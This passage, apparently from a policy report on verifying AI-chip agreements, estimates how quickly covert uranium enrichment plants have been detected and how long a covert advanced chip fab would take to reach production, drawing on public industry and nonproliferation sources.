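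Four of the nine plants became known for reasons that had little to do with anyone's search. North Korea and Argentina revealed their own, and Iraq's two came to light after it lost a war. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that each plant stayed hidden for at least a certain number of years, but nobody can say how much longer it would have stayed hidden. Counting these plants as detections would make the verifiers look more effective than they were, and so would leaving them out, because the years they stayed hidden are also evidence.

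### A detection rate from nine plants

The detection rate is the number of detections divided by the total years that plants spent hidden. A censored plant adds its years to that total but does not count as a detection. The years below run from the start of work to the earliest identification, private or public. They are rounded, and they assume that Iraq began both its plants in 1988, since sources give only "the late 1980s".

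| Plant | Years hidden | What ended the secrecy | Detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2 | Opposition group | Yes |
| Fordow | 4 | Western intelligence | Yes |
| Kangson | 9 | American intelligence | Yes |
| Kahuta | 3 | Foreign intelligence | Yes |
| Yongbyon, new building | 0.5 | Satellite images | Yes |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 1.5 | Owner | No |
| Pilcaniyeu | 5 | Owner | No |
| Tarmiya | 3 | War | No |
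| Ash Sharqat | 3 | War | No |
| Total | 31 | | 5 |

Five detections in 31 years of hiding give a rate of 0.16 a year, or about one every six years. Counting the four censored plants as detections would have raised the rate to 0.29, and dropping them would have raised it to 0.27, so either mistake would make the verifiers look nearly twice as good at detection.

This calculation doesn't rely on output dates, which are the least certain dates in the record. A stricter version counts only the four detections that came before output, and counts each plant's time only until it first enriched uranium. The result is 0.17 if Kangson started up in 2003 and 0.14 if it started in 2009, so the choice of start date makes little difference.

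If the rate r stays constant, the chance of finding a plant within T years is

P(T) = 1 − e^(−rT)

For a plant that takes five years to build, a rate of 0.16 per year gives a 55% chance of detection before it is finished. But that rate is based on only five detections. If discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of five is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average between 1.6 and 11.7. Dividing by 31 years gives a rate between 0.05 and 0.38 per year, so the chance of finding the five-year plant in time is between 23% and 85%. That range includes most estimates someone might have made before seeing the data.

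The next table repeats the sum under other assumptions. Two rows add invented plants that have run for ten years without anyone finding them.

| Cases included | Detections | Hidden years | Rate per year (95% interval) | Chance of detection within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine known plants | 5 | 31 | 0.16 (0.05–0.38) | 55% (23–85%) |
| The same, by public dates only | 5 | 42 | 0.12 (0.04–0.28) | 45% (18–75%) |
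| The nine and one undiscovered plant | 5 | 41 | 0.12 (0.04–0.28) | 46% (18–76%) |
| The nine and two undiscovered plants | 5 | 51 | 0.10 (0.03–0.23) | 39% (15–68%) |
| Only plants begun before 1991 | 1 | 14 | 0.07 (0.002–0.40) | 30% (1–86%) |
| Only plants begun after 1991 | 4 | 17 | 0.24 (0.06–0.60) | 69% (27–95%) |

Two undiscovered plants would cut the estimated rate by well over a third, but the new figure would still be well inside the original interval. It would take about six to lower the estimate to the bottom of the interval. The small number of known cases therefore creates more uncertainty than any modest number of missing ones would.

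The table can't establish that the rate has tripled since 1991, when satellite pictures became easier to buy and the IAEA gained new powers. The estimates do differ by that much, and the increase may well be real, but the earlier estimate is based on Kahuta alone and the two intervals overlap almost completely.

The real uncertainty is wider than any of these intervals. The formula assumes a steady detection rate, but outsiders probably notice a building site more easily than a finished hall. It also treats the plants as independent, but seven of the nine were in three countries, and analysts recognised the new building at Yongbyon partly because they already knew what Kangson looked like.

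### How typical the famous plants are

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) introduced a much longer list, a dataset of the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012 (reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel). They found that 31 countries had built at least one plant, and that only ten of them went on to acquire nuclear weapons. The first version of the dataset had 241 plants, and the version published as Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) has 253.

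By their count, 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret. The detection rate is based on nine plants in five countries, so it leaves out at least 16 of the countries that built secret plants. Secrecy at the start was evidently normal, and the famous cases are a small share of the secret cases.

The larger group is not a fair comparison either, since many of its plants are nothing like Natanz. About 40% of the plants in the original dataset were laboratories. The first entry in *nl_1.2_df*, a copy of the data prepared for statistical software, is an Algerian reprocessing laboratory marked as covert. Taking years to notice a laboratory like that would have been a much less serious failure than overlooking Kangson.

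The dataset also does not include the missing lead times. It records when construction and operation began and whether the work started in secret, but not when outsiders found out. Someone would have to research that date for each covert plant. This would improve the estimate of the detection rate more than any other single step, because even twenty detections at the same rate would narrow the interval to roughly 0.10 to 0.25.

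The dataset's operating dates can still change the lead time calculated for an individual case. It lists Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant as under construction from 1979 and operating from 1987. The world had about four years' notice if lead time is measured to regular operation, instead of none if it is measured to the enrichment success Argentina announced in 1983.

Kangson shows that even a careful list can miss a plant. Fuhrmann and Tkach required at least two independent public sources to list a plant, and they judged that any remaining secret plants were probably recent and in countries already under suspicion. Kangson was in such a country, North Korea, but it was more than a decade old and still unknown to the public when their paper appeared.

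### Kemp's case that small plants can stay hidden

Every plant that outsiders detected had, or would have had, room for thousands of centrifuges. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former State Department adviser, has argued that a state could manage with a far smaller plant. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials, and that detecting a secret programme would be "enormously difficult".

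Kemp argues that a centrifuge plant can be far smaller than the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed about 12,000 people and covered 44 acres. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he says that a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it for perhaps $20 million in 2014.

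Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier to building centrifuges gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools surpassed what a centrifuge requires. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Running a research programme remains difficult, and he thinks poor organisation held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

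Foreign agencies first suspected Iran, Iraq and North Korea because of what they were buying abroad. If Kemp is right, a competent state could make its own rotors and bearings, so there would be no suspicious foreign orders to notice.

The plant itself also releases little for a sensor to detect. Kemp's *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (2008) proposed looking instead for the factories that make uranium hexafluoride, because they might leak particles into the air. He wanted more research before judging whether this would work. His review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), found that nobody had deployed a robust system of this kind, partly because of high costs and simple countermeasures. He expected verification to depend on other methods in the long run.

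American officials had heard much of this half a century earlier. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) collects the declassified papers. In February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small clandestine centrifuge plant for a few weapons. They thought a modest building would be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country. A Union Carbide team of at most fifteen people then learned to make all the parts and had a working cascade within fifteen months.

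The analysts also estimated how many years different countries would need, and they became more cautious after four years.

| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964, with knowledge of American work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with an industrial country's help | Unable to do it alone | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

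Pakistan, using stolen European designs, roughly kept to this schedule. Iran took about two decades, even with Pakistani assistance. Kemp and the Union Carbide analysts were assessing what a capable team could do. Real programmes have often been slower, which has given outsiders extra years to find them.

### Wider inspection powers since Iraq

Baker is more optimistic, because he starts from what inspectors have achieved. He distinguishes between two sets of inspection rules. The older comprehensive safeguards agreements let the IAEA check the material and sites that a state declares, but were not designed to find secret plants. After the discoveries in Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplement that more than half of the non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have since adopted.

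Under the Additional Protocol a state must report many things that the older rules did not cover, including centrifuge workshops, uranium mines and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go anywhere else in the country, with some limits. There they first take environmental samples, and they may look around and make other measurements only if the samples leave the matter unresolved. A state that says it cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

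In practice, the newer agreements make it easier to follow up a suspicion. Under the older ones, the IAEA could in theory demand a special inspection, but it rarely did because governments expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first. Now an undeclared centrifuge workshop is suspicious in itself, even before anyone finds the plant it supplies.

Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards that include the Additional Protocol. But he calls these safeguards "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, because no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant while subject to them. The one partial test he cites is Iran during the years it followed the protocol. Inspectors took samples at three suspect sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain, but they never established exactly what had happened there.

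A perfect record over so few trials is weak evidence. If a system has caught every one of n cheats, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That limit is 26% for ten catches out of ten and 95% for one out of one. The absence of known attempts could mean that the protocol deterred cheats, that governments intending to cheat declined to sign it, or that somebody cheated successfully.

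The IAEA also has no reliable way of its own to find the first clue. For the most sensitive material at declared sites, it aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion, but it publishes no comparable process for finding secret plants. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA had investigated undeclared facilities and found that routine inspection had prompted none of the investigations. Tips from intelligence agencies prompted those in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and inspectors in Iraq had exceptional powers after the war. The process is slow even without a suspect site. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

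Kemp and Baker disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp is mostly right about physical signatures: nobody found any of the nine plants by sampling the air, and analysts with only the buildings to go on argued about Kangson for years. Baker's record shows that defectors, informants and careless purchases still expose programmes, and that inspectors with legal access can then confirm a suspicion. The record includes no plant of the kind Kemp describes, with about a thousand home-made machines in an ordinary building, either because nobody has built one or because nobody has found one. The detection rate of 0.16 a year therefore applies to large plants, mostly in countries that foreign agencies were already watching, and is probably too high for a small plant in a country that has attracted no suspicion.

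Of the 31 countries Fuhrmann and Tkach studied, 27 had a foreign government's help with at least one plant. A programme with no foreign suppliers is therefore unusual, and there is little evidence of how well one could stay secret.

### How often intelligence agencies are right

Inspectors depend on tips, so the quality of those tips matters. Several scholars have checked old intelligence estimates against what later emerged, and their results seem contradictory at first.

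Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. He counted an assessment as correct if it gave better than even odds and the country did seek weapons, or worse than even odds and it did not. Nearly 80% were correct. Accuracy rose sharply, from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960, according to his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. When analysts were certain that a country would seek weapons, they were right only 43% of the time in the first two years, but 94% of the time from 1960. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. New spy satellites do not explain it, because they were mostly pointed at countries other than those where the estimates improved.

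Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, rates American and British estimates even higher, with well over 90% correct during the Cold War. Continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. When agencies have erred since the 1960s, they have underestimated a programme ten times as often as they have exaggerated one. He also found that strict IAEA inspections were associated with better intelligence, even where inspectors were only checking declared sites, which supports Baker. But estimates were less accurate for programmes that imported a lot, which is a problem for anyone who relies on watching trade.

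Other researchers find the opposite bias. Alexander Montgomery-Amo, a political scientist whose work Koch describes in *Weapons grade*, reviewed American analyses of sixteen countries thought to have pursued the bomb and found that nine of the analyses had exaggerated the countries' capabilities. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), also covered sixteen states and found overestimates much more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. It attributed this mainly to the influence of existing policy on analysts. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reports that nuclear weapons spread more slowly than most experts had forecast, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies.

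Some of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. An agency can overestimate how many countries will soon have the bomb while underestimating the progress of the few that are really trying. Montgomery-Amo covers only suspected proliferators, so it gives agencies no credit for correctly ignoring everyone else. All of these studies grade judgements about intentions or progress, and none measures how long an agency took to find a particular building. A score of 90% is therefore no reason to expect agencies to detect 90% of secret plants, let alone to detect them in time.

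The grades also depend on which plants have been found, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm until someone finds the plant. In the summer of 2010, Montgomery-Amo included North Korea in his list of American exaggerations and thought the warnings about its centrifuge programme looked dubious. Hecker visited Yongbyon that November. The programme was real, though the CIA's forecast of bomb production may still have been too high.

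## How long a fab takes from ground-breaking to production

Nobody has yet found a covert chip fab, so estimates of how fast one could start producing have to come from openly built fabs. C.C. Wei, chairman of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, told investors in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years in total. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* gives the same range for a typical fab.

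Companies use the word "production" loosely. A fab starts its first wafers, finishes them about three months later, moves on to regular output of saleable chips and eventually reaches its planned capacity. "Volume production" usually means that regular output has begun, which can be long before the fab reaches full capacity. TSMC dates volume production at its first Arizona fab to late 2024, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) described that fab as still ramping up in July 2026. Unless otherwise stated, the times below run from ground-breaking to the start of volume production and exclude the climb to full capacity.

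### The stages of the work

SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, divides fab construction into three phases. Builders put up and enclose the structure, fit it out with mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, and then install and connect the tools.

The shell is a large job in itself. A modern fab with 40,000 square metres of cleanroom takes 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement, about 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and 30 to 40 million hours of work to build, according to figures reported in Semiconductor Digest from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs.

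During fit-out, workers connect the cleanroom to supplies of filtered air, very pure water and gases, and to drains. Chipmakers then check that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable before moving in production tools, according to 3DTested's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Most tools take hours or days to install and tune, but the best lithography machines take much longer. Exyte's example fab has 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, so workers must make about 100,000 connections.

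A fab may not produce working chips even when all its tools are running. Engineers have to send wafers through the whole process, find the steps that damage them, adjust those steps and try again. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025), citing Nikkei, reports that this qualification and the first production ramp can take up to a year after tool installation. Advanced chips may take longer because they need more than 1,000 steps.

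A wafer spends three months in the fab, which limits how fast engineers can learn. If the process has 1,000 steps, the wafer goes through about eleven a day. If engineers waited for each batch to finish before correcting the process, they would get four attempts a year. They get more by staggering batches and testing short parts of the process separately. But when a fault appears only in the finished chip, each attempted fix still takes about three months to check.

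| Stage | Typical time | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 6–14 months before ground-breaking | Detailed design continues during construction |
| Site and shell | 12–18 months | Off-site work on utilities |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 6–12 months | The end of the shell work |
| Tool installation and first qualification | 6–12 months | Fit-out of other parts of the cleanroom |
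| Further qualification and early ramp | Up to 12 months after installation | Installation of more tools |
| Processing one wafer | About 3 months | Other batches |
| Ramp to full capacity | 12–24 months | Installation of more tools |

The durations for the three building stages are rough figures from *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*, a web page by the software vendor iFactory. End to end, they total 24 to 42 months, which is at least consistent with Wei's two to three years.

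Fast builders overlap the stages. They can pour foundations while designers are still working on the upper floors, because the early drawings usually cover only piles, foundations and underground work, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*. They can also install tools in one half of a cleanroom while fitting out the other. They can't install tools until the air around them is clean, or finish a wafer until they have at least one working tool for every step, though tools that add capacity can arrive later. The shortest possible schedule is therefore the time it takes to enclose the building, clean the air, install one complete set of tools and process the first wafer, which takes three months.

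Owners also need to choose the manufacturing process early. The construction company JE Dunn says in *Closing the Loop* that it plans backwards from tool installation, because the tools determine what the building has to supply. TSMC originally planned to make 6- and 7-nanometre chips at its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan. (These names label generations of technology and no longer measure anything on the chip.) When TSMC considered switching to 4-nanometre chips in 2025, TrendForce reported that the change could require design adjustments and delay the project. By April 2026 TSMC had settled on 3-nanometre chips, with volume production planned for 2028.

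### Construction times since 1990

The largest set of dates is in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was shortest in Japan, at 584 days, and longest in South-East Asia, at 781. It was 654 days in Taiwan, 701 in China and 736 in the Americas.

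In the United States, the average time from ground-breaking to production rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. In China, it fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. VerWey cautions that foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the advanced fabs in China, so the Chinese average partly reflects their experience.

Building a smaller fab may not save much time. In China, fabs with at least 100,000 wafer starts per month took 655 days on average, slightly less than Chinese fabs as a whole. In Taiwan, fabs of that size took 731 days, somewhat more than the Taiwanese average, but that figure covers only a handful of fabs.

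All these averages are probably too short for a fab that makes AI chips. Most of the 635 fabs made older and simpler chips, and VerWey's count leaves out design and permits. The sample also contains only fabs that had started production by December 2020. This excludes abandoned projects, as well as any project that broke ground in late 2019 and didn't start production within about a year.

Exyte's more recent figures include the preparatory work and run until a fab can start its first wafers. The Tom's Hardware article *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* breaks them down by region.

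| Region | Permits and design before construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Europe | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |

Building a fab takes 19 months longer in the United States than in Taiwan, with 8 of the extra months coming before construction and 11 during it. Tom's Hardware attributes the difference to slow permits and to American builders not working round the clock. Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz also credits experience, saying that Taiwanese drawings contain half as much as Western ones because the crews already know what to do. A government building its own fab could save a few months of preparation by skipping permits, but it would have a harder time making up for the lack of such experienced crews.

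Taiwan's 13 months of construction is much shorter than VerWey's figure of 642 days, or 21 months, for Taiwanese fabs in the 2010s, at least partly because the two figures have different endpoints. A fab that can start wafers still needs months of qualification, so 13 months is well short of the time to production.

### Fabs built since 2020

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years. The company broke ground in 2021, according to Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026). It moved in the first tool in December 2022 and began volume production in late 2024. TSMC had originally promised production in 2024, then postponed it to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers, but narrowly met the original date. NIST, the US standards agency, had expected production by the first half of 2025. Yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according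 to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The fab uses a 4-nanometre process that was already running in Taiwan, so its engineers had a working example to match.

TSMC's second Arizona fab shows how long a finished building can stand without tools. TSMC completed construction in April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council, but Chen gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for the tools' arrival. Some of those roughly eighteen months presumably go to fit-out. Commercial timing can also matter, because tool installation accounts for about half the cost of a fab and owners sometimes leave shells empty when demand is weak. The target for volume production is the second half of 2027, which would be 7 to 14 months after the tools arrive, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2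 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC had planned on 2028 until its American customers asked it to move faster.

Intel took about four years to build and open Fab 52, also in Arizona. Work began in 2021 and the fab opened on 9 October 2025, as heise online's *Manufacturing process 18A* reports. Intel described it that day as fully operational, with high-volume production due before the end of the year. Intel had the advantage of an established site, since its *Press Kit* (2025) lists Fab 52 as the fifth high-volume fab on the campus, but it was also introducing a new manufacturing process, 18A.

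The first Kumamoto fab was quicker, taking two years and eight months from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production in December 2024. TSMC and its Japanese partners built it round the clock and opened the building in February 2024. Its chips belong to much older generations, from 28 to 12 nanometres, which are easier to make.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, had never made a chip when it broke ground on a fab in Hokkaido in September 2023. It installed its first advanced lithography machine in December 2024 and started a pilot line in April 2025, 19 months after ground-breaking. By July 2025 it had made working test transistors, and it was aiming for volume production in 2027. Rapidus had government funding, a process licensed from IBM and access to the best foreign tools, whereas a covert newcomer could probably count only on government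 funding.

| Fab | Ground-breaking | Volume production | Time | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2 years 8 months | Old, already running in Taiwan |
| TSMC Arizona, first | 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3.5 years | Advanced, already running in Taiwan |
| Intel Fab 52 | 2021 | Due late 2025 | About 4 years | New, from Intel's own development site |
| Rapidus | September 2023 | Planned for 2027 | About 4 years | New, licensed from IBM |

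The three fabs built by established companies each took at least a year longer than the average VerWey found for their region. Kumamoto took 32 months, compared with a Japanese average of 19, and the two Arizona fabs took 42 or more, compared with an American average of 30 in the 2010s. VerWey measured to the start of production, which may come somewhat before volume production, but probably not a year before. The old averages are therefore best read as a lower limit.

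TSMC may soon build a fab in Taiwan faster than any of these four. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the company planned to add a 3-nanometre fab to its existing Tainan cluster, with production due in the first half of 2028. If ground-breaking and announcement roughly coincide, that is 15 to 20 months. Conditions there are about as favourable as they get, because the same engineers would be adding a fab to a site that already runs the process. At the other extreme, TrendForce reports that Elon Musk's Terafab, a chipmaking venture that became public in 2026, aims to start production around 2029. When asked about Terafab, Wei told investors that there were "no shortcuts".

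### Copying a process and developing one

A company that copies a process already knows the process works, and has the settings for each tool, a list of known faults and engineers who can recognise them. TSMC expands abroad with processes it has already run in Taiwan. Its 3-nanometre process began to ramp up there in the fourth quarter of 2022, so it will be nearly five years old when it reaches volume production in Arizona. The company keeps its newest processes in Taiwan because, Wei says, they need "tight integration with R&D operations" while they ramp up.

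Intel also develops each process at one site and then moves it to another. TweakTown reports that Intel processed all its 18A wafers at its development site in Oregon before running the first ones in Arizona. An owner with another fab can therefore develop a process while the new fab is being built, but a state with no other fab has to finish the new one before it can begin most of the process development.

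Even leading chipmakers take years to develop a new process. TSMC started volume production of 2-nanometre chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, three years after 3-nanometre chips, and schedules the next full generation for 2028. Intel's 10-nanometre process arrived about three years late, which heise online blames for the end of the company's undisputed lead in PC processors.

China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), provides the best evidence of how long development takes with restricted tools. When Liang Mong-song, a veteran of TSMC and Samsung, became its co-chief executive in October 2017, the company's most advanced process was 28-nanometre. SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019. In a resignation letter of December 2020 (he stayed), Liang wrote that SMIC had finished developing a 7-nanometre process and could start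 trial production the following April. By mid-2021 a simple bitcoin-mining chip of the 7-nanometre class was on sale. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in August 2023, used a far more complex 7-nanometre-class processor made by SMIC.

SMIC took a little under four years from Liang's arrival to sell a simple 7-nanometre-class chip, and almost six to supply chips for a popular phone. The two-year gap matters here because AI processors are larger than either chip and more easily ruined by defects.

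SMIC may not have developed its process from scratch. TechInsights, a company that analyses chips by taking them apart, thought the bitcoin chip looked like a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology, and Liang had spent much of his career at TSMC. SMIC also had foreign tools, including deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. These use a longer wavelength than the most advanced machines, so they have to expose some layers several times to get the same detail. A state with neither the people nor the machines would probably take longer. China would not have to repeat those six years, because a covert Chinese fab could copy SMIC's working 7-nanometre-class process.

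### Memory, packaging and lithography

A finished processor is only part of an AI chip. If the owner builds the missing plants at the same time as the fab, the slowest of them decides the date:

first AI chips = latest of (processors ready, memory ready, packaging ready) + time to assemble and test

Suppose the fab delivers good processors in month 40, the packaging plant is ready in month 30, and the memory plant is ready in month 60. The first AI chips would then come after month 60, even if the fab were finished a year earlier.

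Packaging is less complex than wafer fabrication, IAPS notes, but joining the processor to its memory still takes specialised equipment. A packaging plant can also come later than the fab it serves. TSMC's Arizona fab was already making processors for Nvidia's latest AI chips in 2025, but the company began early construction of its first packaging plant there only in 2026, so it has to send finished wafers elsewhere for packaging in the meantime. New packaging methods also take time. TSMC is building a pilot line for one that would handle larger chips, and Wei expects production "a couple of years later".

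High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make. It needs a separate fab with its own process, and the maker then has to thin the finished memory chips, drill connections through them and stack them without ruining any. Each stack also sits on a base chip that controls it, and TSMC now lists those base chips among the products that use its 3-nanometre process. A state without a memory industry would have to build a second fab, which would take two to three years, and develop a second process.

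It could instead buy memory before the agreement and store it, which would remove the delay but limit the output. At five stacks per processor, a million stacks would supply 200,000 H100-type chips. Once the stored memory ran out, any further processors the fab made would be unusable for their intended purpose.

Having to invent the lithography machines would cause the longest delay. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the commercial extreme-ultraviolet machines, delivered its first prototypes to research centres in 2006. Chipmakers did not use the technology in volume production until thirteen years later, in 2019, even though ASML had a friendly market and suppliers from several countries. A second developer knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it. China had built a prototype by early 2025 and was reportedly aiming for working chips by 2028, although people close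 to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even 2030 would be only five years after the prototype, much faster than ASML managed.

SMIC has shown that a state can make useful chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines if it has enough of the older deep-ultraviolet ones. Most states cannot make either kind. Before a covert fab could operate, they would have to smuggle or stockpile machines, or develop their own, which could take longer than all the other steps combined.

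### How secrecy changes the schedule

Most of the ways open projects save time depend on other companies. A chipmaker can normally choose among builders, and toolmakers send their own engineers to install and repair their machines. A covert project would have fewer suppliers and might have to repair broken machines without the manufacturer's help.

Ordinary projects already face these shortages. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, written during the American building boom, describes too few experienced builders and late deliveries of important mechanical and electrical equipment, even when companies ordered well in advance. TSMC told investors in April 2026 that its supply was still very tight, although it was bringing forward as much equipment as it could. If the industry's best customer has to wait, a buyer who can't explain what the equipment is for will probably wait longer. One missing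 type of tool can hold up the whole fab, because every wafer has to go through every step.

Compartmenting staff would also slow the work. Secret programmes usually tell each worker only what the job requires, but a fault in one of 1,000 steps may not show up until hundreds of steps later, and tracing it means comparing notes across the whole line. Sharing information can save time during construction too. McKinsey describes a fab project that cut eight weeks from its timeline partly by giving all relevant staff a shared view of progress. A programme that forbade such sharing would lose those savings, and would probably lose more time during qualification, when the engineers depend on one another most.

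An owner could save much of that time by starting with a suitable empty building, which avoids most of the 12 to 18 months for the shell. North Korea saved time this way when it turned a fuel-rod workshop at Yongbyon into a centrifuge hall in a year and a half. Fabs have stricter building requirements, however. An ordinary warehouse would need extensive rebuilding because chipmaking tools are extremely sensitive to vibration, as VerWey points out, and Exyte's example fab needs thousands of connections for water, gas and power. A disused fab or an unfinished shell would be far more useful.

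Stockpiled tools remove the wait for deliveries, and they matter more than any other preparation if export controls are tight. An experienced team shortens nearly every stage. Exyte's comparison of Taiwan and the United States suggests that experience, permits and working hours together can halve the total time. SMIC's rapid progress under Liang suggests that a few people who have done the work before can save years of development. A project that has to exclude such people for security reasons loses the benefit of their experience.

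A secret line inside a declared fab would need almost no construction. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools in Tainan to make 3-nanometre chips, and it shifts capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines as demand changes. A state that already ran a suitable process could start making forbidden chips on part of its equipment once it had a design and a set of photomasks, and the first wafers would take three months. A state misusing a declared enrichment plant would likewise have finished almost all the slow work before it started cheating.

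### Three schedules

The schedules below are for a separate covert fab. They are in months from the start of site work, so they exclude the 6 to 14 months Exyte allows for earlier design and permits.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Existing shell or disused fab | New | New |
| Tools | All in stock | Mostly in stock, with some delays | Restricted, with some substitutes still in development |
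| Process | Copied by engineers who have run it | Copied by a partly new team | Developed on site |
| Memory and packaging | In stock or already running | Ready by the time the fab is | Developed alongside the fab |
| Ready for the first tools | Month 6 | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| First finished wafers | Month 12 | Month 33 | Month 45 |
| Start of volume production | Month 20 | Month 48 | Month 84 |
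| Full planned capacity | Month 32 | Month 66 | Month 108 |

The fast schedule takes 20 months, with six to prepare the building and fourteen more to reach volume production. Fourteen months is the slow end of what TSMC plans for its second Arizona fab, which leaves a little room for delays caused by secrecy. No open fab in the recent record has gone from an empty shell to volume production of advanced chips in 20 months, though TSMC would take about that long in Tainan, even with a new building, if its plan holds. The schedule is close to the minimum for a separate fab, and only a state with an advanced chip industry and years of preparation could plausibly meet it.

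In the middle schedule, the fab takes two years to become ready for tools and two more to reach volume production. TSMC's first Arizona fab also took two years from the arrival of its first tool to volume production, but its total was about six months shorter. The extra six months is a guess at how much secrecy would delay the work, since nobody has data on it, and a badly disrupted supply of tools could easily cause a year's delay. A state such as China, copying a process it already has into a new building, would probably be closer to this schedule than to the others.

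In the slow schedule, process development follows construction. The 54 months from first tools to volume production fall between the time SMIC took to make a simple 7-nanometre-class chip and the time it took to make a phone processor. The full seven years would be realistic for a state with some chipmaking experience and a supply of usable lithography machines. A beginner could take much longer, as could a project whose memory plant fell behind.

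The last row uses Wei's range of one to two years for ramping, with 12 months in the fast schedule, 18 in the middle one and 24 in the slow one. If the state must first develop its own lithography machines, adding five years to the slow schedule is optimistic, and ASML's history would justify adding more than ten.

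## How much AI compute matters and when a new fab would reach it

A fab in volume production can make a few thousand working AI chips a month or tens of thousands, depending on its yield. There is no agreed threshold for a strategically significant amount of compute, so an analyst has to choose one to estimate when a new fab would reach it.

AI compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory, networking and software, so it overstates the capability of Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could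 not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### Candidates for a significant amount

The simplest threshold is a fixed amount, such as 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A secret stock of 100,000 would therefore have roughly equaled OpenAI's total at the end of 2023, but only 6% of its total two years later.

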